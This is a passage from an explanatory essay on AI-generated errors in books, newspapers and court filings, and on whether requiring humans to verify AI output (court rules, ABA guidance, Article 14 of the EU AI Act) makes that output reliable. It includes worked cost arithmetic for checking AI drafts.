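The errors varied. The journalist Kara Swisher did not think a remark attributed to her sounded like her, and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that one attributed to her misrepresented her views. Words that Meredith Broussard had spoken in a radio interview appeared as a quotation from her book. Several words in a quotation from the philosopher Lee McIntyre were invented, although he said that the quotation did not distort his position.

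Rosenbaum has not published the notes or the fact-checker's report, so it is unclear where the check failed. He may not have marked the quotations as coming from AI, in which case the fact-checker would not have known to check them closely. Or the fact-checker may have confirmed the substance of a passage without comparing its wording with the original. Kyle Orland of *Ars Technica* suggested that fact-checkers are used to assuming that an author has copied direct quotations accurately. That assumption is reasonable when a writer works from a transcript, because any mistakes will usually be slips. But a chatbot can produce a fluent sentence that the speaker never said, and quotation marks make it look more reliable than a paraphrase.

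*Wired* published an excerpt two days after the book appeared, and its editors later said that they had verified every quotation in the excerpt. This shows that a magazine can check quotations in a short text, but not that *Wired* would have caught the book's false quotations, because the excerpt may have contained none of them.

Rosenbaum promised to correct future editions, but copies already sold will keep the errors. He said that fact-checking had worked "incredibly effectively, but not a hundred percent". That claim cannot be judged without knowing how many errors the fact-checker removed, and he gave no figure.

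### A supplement that the newsroom did not review

In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a supplement without involving its editorial staff. Ten of the 15 books on the supplement's summer reading list did not exist, including novels attributed to well-known writers such as Isabel Allende.

The newspaper's owner, Chicago Public Media, explained that a freelance writer had used AI to produce material for King Features, a company that sells ready-made content to newspapers. The *Sun-Times* published the section without review by its own editors and did not tell readers that it came from outside. The writer acknowledged that he had not checked the list.

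As in the Illinois law firm, the text passed through organisations that could have checked it, and each could assume that someone earlier had done so. The fault was easier to find here, because anyone searching a library catalogue or an online bookshop could have found within minutes that most of the titles were fake. The editors never saw the page, so more training in spotting hallucinations would not have helped them.

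### Whether checks and sanctions reduced errors

The best evidence that checking removes errors comes from ACL, where a program and human experts kept more than 100 papers with invented references out of the proceedings. Checks have also worked in individual legal cases, such as the New York bankruptcy case *Prince Global*, where opposing lawyers noticed invented citations in an emergency motion and told the side that had filed it, which then reported the errors to the court. These examples don't give a detection rate, because nobody has published a count of the fake citations that the checks missed.

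There is no comparable evidence that sanctions make lawyers more careful. *Who Checks the Citations?* reports that courts have turned to heavier sanctions after finding lighter ones insufficient, and describes sanctions as reactive and uneven. In June 2026, another federal appeals court wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". Judges see a growing number of errors, but that number can grow even if sanctions deter many people.

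Warnings do not always stop lawyers from filing false citations. The *Flycatcher* lawyer filed two more after his first. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes another New York case in which a party kept filing motions with invented cases after a court had fined it, referred its lawyer for discipline and restricted further filings. Those earlier penalties were mainly for other misconduct, so the case is weaker evidence that warnings fail. Court records also understate how well deterrence works, because a lawyer who changes their habits after one fine does not appear in a second decision.

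Fines alone may be too small to change behaviour. Suppose that a lawyer spends ten minutes reading each of 60 cited cases. At $575 an hour, the rate that Judge Failla accepted for the lawyer who exposed the fakes in *Flycatcher*, those ten hours are worth $5,750. The Louisiana fine was $1,000, so it would have been cheaper than checking even if the lawyer had been certain to be caught. This comparison leaves out damage to reputation, referral to disciplinary authorities and the chance of losing the case, which matter more to most lawyers. It also assumes that the lawyer bears the cost of checking, though one who charges by the hour can often bill the client for it.

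Florida's certification rule offers a way to find out whether a formal duty helps. Researchers could take random samples of filings from before and after 15 June 2026, both in Florida and in states without such a rule, and look up every citation. In an invented example, the share of filings with a hallucination falls from 3% to 2% in Florida and rises from 3% to 4% elsewhere. The estimated effect of the rule is

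(2 − 3) − (4 − 3) = −2 percentage points

Random samples are needed because the rule might also prompt Florida's judges to look harder, so reported cases could rise even as errors fell. Conferences could run a simpler test by publishing the share of submissions with invented references each year. If that share falls among new submissions after the 2026 rejections, authors are probably checking more, but if it falls only among published papers, the organisers' screening is removing the invented references.

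## Does a duty to verify make the output reliable?

Many organisations let people use text from a language model on condition that a person verifies it first. Since June 2026, for example, judges in New York State have been able to adopt a rule for documents written with AI. Whoever files one must review it carefully and make sure that it contains no invented cases or other material. Policies like this rarely spell out their reasoning, but it seems to run as follows:

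1. A competent person can tell right output from wrong.
2. A person who has to answer for the text will check it.
3. Checking takes less time than the tool saves.
4. The arrangement therefore keeps the benefit of the tool and removes the risk.

The conclusion is too strong even if the premises are mostly true, since a reviewer who finds 80% of the errors leaves 20% in the text. A weaker conclusion, that the arrangement keeps some of the benefit and lowers the risk, may well be right. But the premises are in tension, because careful checking makes a reviewer more likely to find the errors but uses up the time that the tool saved.

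### Errors that a reviewer cannot see

How many errors people catch varies widely. Lay readers with passages from the source caught about 80% of wrong answers in one experiment, while doctors in another missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Omissions are especially hard to catch. Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence*, an analysis of New York's court rules on AI, that the only way to find a binding decision missing from a legal draft is to redo the research. That is slightly overstated, because a specialist may remember the missing case. Emergency doctors, for example, restored details that an AI scribe had left out, but reviewers relying on memory will miss anything they never knew.

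Even for errors in the text itself, checking isn't always easier than writing. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) points out that some false claims conflict with arithmetic or a well-indexed fact, while others take as much expertise to detect as to avoid. Anyone can look up the year of a court decision, but to judge whether the decision still binds a court after two later rulings have narrowed it, a reviewer needs to know the law about as well as someone qualified to write the sentence.

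One reply is that reviewers don't have to detect every kind of error if they know which kinds a tool makes and use it only where those errors are easy to see. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 takes a similar position. It says lawyers should understand a tool's capabilities and limitations, and may check less when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results.

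Williams answers that lawyers don't have the evidence to do this. They would need to know how often a tool fails at a particular task, how serious the failures are and how easily a reviewer can spot them. Existing studies measure how often a few products failed at one point in time. A lawyer's own experience of using a tool to summarise short documents may not carry over to drafting arguments from long ones, where the tool fails in other ways. A model's performance can also change while its name stays the same. For now, a competent reviewer can be fairly confident of finding an invented case, but has no good way to estimate how many omissions and misreadings remain.

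### Responsibility without control

Under the earlier rule, a check is worthwhile if p × d × L > k. Making reviewers liable raises L, their loss from an error, so more checks become worthwhile to them. Liability doesn't raise d, the chance that a check reveals the error, or lower k, the effort of checking, so a heavier penalty will not help reviewers find errors if they cannot see the sources.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person who has responsibility for an automated system but little control over it can absorb the blame when it fails. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator,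 so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the control room's design had misled the operators and managers had let a known fault continue for weeks.

A nurse who has to approve a drafted letter every minute, without the patient's record, would be in a similar position. The comparison works less well for some of the lawyers whom courts have punished, because they chose their own tools and could have looked up the cases.

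Green (2021) makes a related objection to government policy. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in public agencies and found that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask, and that automation bias persists even when people are told to verify the output. The policies create a false sense of security, which helps agencies adopt faulty algorithms and lets agencies and vendors pass the blame to front-line staff. The survey predates ChatGPT, but a hospital that tells doctors to review every AI draft also assumes that they can do so reliably.

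Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and then win public approval. A hospital could produce such evidence by planting errors in test drafts and counting how many its own doctors find in the time they normally have. If they find only a third, the hospital can give them more time, supply the source passages or drop the tool.

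### The case for liability

There is also a good argument for liability, because a person held liable for an error has a reason to look for it and to choose a tool that makes fewer errors or is easier to check. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) states that lawyers now check AI-generated briefs because failing to check costs them more than checking does. Its evidence is that courts have sanctioned lawyers and ordered them to certify their use of AI. This shows that penalties exist, but not that most lawyers check. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case that Williams discusses, a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though their firm had a written policy requiring independent verification.

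Having something to lose doesn't always lead people to check. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examines what people wrote on Reddit about using AI for legal advice. Most of them acted on the advice without reporting any verification, even though they would suffer if it was wrong. Some may have checked without mentioning it. These users also had no professional training or duty, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how lawyers respond to the threat of a fine.

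Liability can lead users to choose better tools only if they can tell which tools are better, and the New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available. Developers are better placed to measure error rates. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that hallucination is a foreseeable engineering risk and not a random glitch, which changes the analysis of legal liability. If the risk is foreseeable, lawyers can less easily plead ignorance, but developers also have a weaker case for leaving all the responsibility with users. It would make sense to hold developers responsible for how often their product fails and what they disclose about it, and users for the checks they had the time and sources to make.

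### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act tries to give reviewers some of the means to do their job. Under Article 14, in the text that the European Commission publishes, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
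- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- stop the system safely.

The article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though national or EU law can exempt police and border authorities. Separate confirmation avoids the problem at the Illinois law firm, where partners reviewed a brief without reading the cases it cited.

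Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act makes the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions, responsible for making reviewers aware of automation bias, even though tiredness, workload, training and the working environment also contribute to it. Those factors are largely up to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary skills, but Article 14 does not require deployers to make those overseers aware of the bias.

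They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat displaying a notice as enough to meet the duty, and they argue that the law should require measures that reduce over-reliance. A provider could also go too far, for example by designing a system that presents sound output as doubtful, which might lead reviewers to reject correct results. Enforcement would be difficult because a regulator often cannot establish what the right decision would have been, and a single mistake doesn't prove bias.

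Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. A system can qualify because it is a product, or a safety component of one, under certain EU safety laws, or because it is used in a listed area such as education, employment, migration or access to essential services. The European Commission estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A general chatbot that a journalist or lawyer uses to draft text will often fall outside these categories. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the classification doesn't depend on whether a system's design encourages automation bias, so a chatbot doesn't become high-risk because it is fluent and persuasive.

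The requirement is also not yet in force. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed it days before that date, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It is therefore too early to know whether the article makes oversight more effective.

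### How long a check can take

The third premise, that checking takes less time than the tool saves, is a matter of arithmetic. Let T be the time a person needs to write a text unaided, t the time needed to get a draft from the model, n the number of claims in the draft and v the average time to check one. Using the model saves time if

t + n × v < T

and therefore if

v < (T − t) / n

If a memo would take 120 minutes to write without a model, and a model's draft takes 10 minutes and contains 40 claims, the break-even checking time is (120 − 10) / 40 = 2.75 minutes per claim. If the reviewer finds four errors and spends five minutes fixing each, only 90 minutes remain for checking, or 2.25 minutes per claim.

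Checking a date against a displayed passage might take half a minute. If all 40 claims were dates, checking them would take 20 minutes and the model would save an hour and a half. Reading a judgment might take 30 minutes, which is the time allowed for almost 11 claims. With three judgments and 37 dates, the memo takes 10 + 90 + 18.5 = 118.5 minutes, so the model saves almost no time. Replacing one more date with a judgment raises the total to 148 minutes, which is longer than the lawyer would have taken without the model.

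### The verification-value paradox

In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that this is common in law. He claims that as AI makes legal work more efficient, the need to verify its output by hand grows correspondingly, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible. In a shorter article, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls this a hypothesis. He reasons that models cannot distinguish accurate statements from inaccurate ones, and users cannot see how a model reached its statements. Lawyers must stand by everything they produce, so they have to check exhaustively. He adds that the more people trust AI, the more its mistakes harm clients.

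These reasons support a duty to check, but they don't establish that checking takes as long as the tool saves. That depends on v, and Yuvaraj gives no reason why v should rise whenever t falls. He has a point, though, about where future savings can come from. In the example above, cutting the drafting time from ten minutes to one would raise the break-even time only from 2.75 to about 2.98 minutes. Once drafting takes almost no time, speeding it up further hardly matters, and whether the tool is worth using depends on how long checking takes.

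*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar point about the whole economy. In its theoretical model, computing power drives down the cost of automating a task, while scarce experts and slow feedback drive up the cost of verifying the result. The model predicts that organisations will deploy unverified output rather than slow down. If so, the failure of the third premise also undermines the second, because people have more reason to skip a check that cancels out the tool's benefit.

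In *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), an article on the Canadian legal website Slaw, a practising lawyer disputes the paradox, arguing that lawyers already verify everything, including memos by junior colleagues and drafts by partners. The lawyer also argues that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one, even with verification, and notes that Yuvaraj provides no measurements to show otherwise. The article gives no timings either, although it refers to experience at firms that use the tools.

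Much of this disagreement depends on what T includes. In the example with four judgments, T was 120 minutes, but just reading the judgments would take that long. The figure makes sense only if the lawyer already knew the cases or would have cited them without reading them. If the lawyer would have had to read them and then spend 120 minutes writing, T is 240 minutes and the model saves 92 minutes. Checking adds time only when it goes beyond the reading the lawyer would have done without the model.

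The Slaw article also claims that many litigators don't read the cases they rely on, and copy citations from older documents instead. If so, a careful user of AI may well be slower than a careless lawyer working without it, but that is a poor argument against AI. In a comment under the article, a reader defends the paradox by pointing out that it can take a long time to be sure an invented case doesn't exist, a problem that citations from a textbook or a legal database don't present. The commenter adds that lawyers must also look for what the model has left out.

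The paradox therefore seems most plausible for legal research, where a model may cite unfamiliar or invented cases, and least plausible when lawyers draft from documents they have already read. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly distinguishes low-stakes tasks, which need little checking, from core legal work, which needs a lot.

### Checking only some of the claims

A reviewer can avoid the paradox by checking less. If only five of the 40 claims could do serious harm, the 110 minutes saved on drafting allow 22 minutes for each. This is sensible for an internal memo in which the other 35 claims are background. But if each of those 35 has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about half of such memos (1 − 0.98³⁵) will contain at least one unchecked error. Lawyers can't check only some of the cases cited in a court filing, since courts expect them to read every one.

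Checking a random sample works well in e-discovery, the search through a company's files for documents relevant to a lawsuit. Courts have accepted software for this task for more than a decade. Williams gives three reasons why the software's reliability can be measured: the set of documents is fixed, people can establish the right answer for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is a rate, so missing 5% of the documents may be acceptable. This differs from a legal brief, where a single invented case can be a serious failure.

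If one of 40 claims in a brief is false, a lawyer who checks ten at random has only a 25% chance of picking it. A firm could still sample claims from hundreds of similar memos to estimate how often a tool fails at that task, so Williams goes too far in stating that statistical methods don't apply to generated text. The estimate would help the firm decide how much to check in future, but wouldn't show that the unchecked claims in any one memo are right.

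Another option is to give every claim a light check and examine only the doubtful ones more closely. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tested this with two automatic checkers on 495 claims. Jev, a small model, sent the 29.9% of claims it was least confident about to a large language model that cost 187 times as much to use. The combination cost $2.92 per thousand claims, compared with $8.93 for the large model alone, but its rate of accepting false claims was 5.1 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 9.1). The experiment involved no human reviewers, and both authors work for a company that sells claim verification. It does illustrate a risk for people who use the same approach, since a false claim gets no second look if the first check passes it with confidence.

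### What happens as models become more accurate

Better models should make a duty to verify less important, but reviewers may also become less vigilant when they seldom find an error. Reduced vigilance can cancel out a modest improvement in the model, but not one that removes more errors than the reviewers used to. Suppose drafts used to contain ten errors and reviewers removed 70% of them, leaving three. If a new model makes five errors and reviewers relax so much that they remove only 20%, four remain, one more than before. If the new model makes only two errors, the text is better than before even if nobody checks it.

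This counts all errors equally. If people start to use a more accurate model for more important work, each remaining error may do more harm.

Checking also finds fewer errors for the same effort as errors become rarer. At 33 seconds per check, the pace of lay readers with source passages, a reviewer spends about five and a half minutes per error when one claim in ten is wrong. When one claim in a thousand is wrong, finding an error takes more than nine hours on average, even if the reviewer never misses one. Few people could stay alert for that long, and the effort wouldn't be worthwhile for most texts, though it might be for a drug dose.

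There is little evidence on how vigilantly people check language model output. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 law students in India, in which those who had come across fabricated citations said they verified more often. This fits the idea that people check less when they rarely see errors. But, as in the Romanian hospital survey, people who check more may simply find more errors, and the answers were self-reported. A better test would randomly assign people drafts with errors in either 20% or 2% of the claims and compare the share of errors each group finds.

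The same paper tested models on Indian law. The models answered questions about established contract principles and older cases with confidence, but often made confident mistakes about recent changes to statutes, such as the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act. The highest rate of confident errors was 31.7%. A lawyer who has seen a model answer many questions about settled law correctly may therefore not check its answer about a statute that has recently changed.
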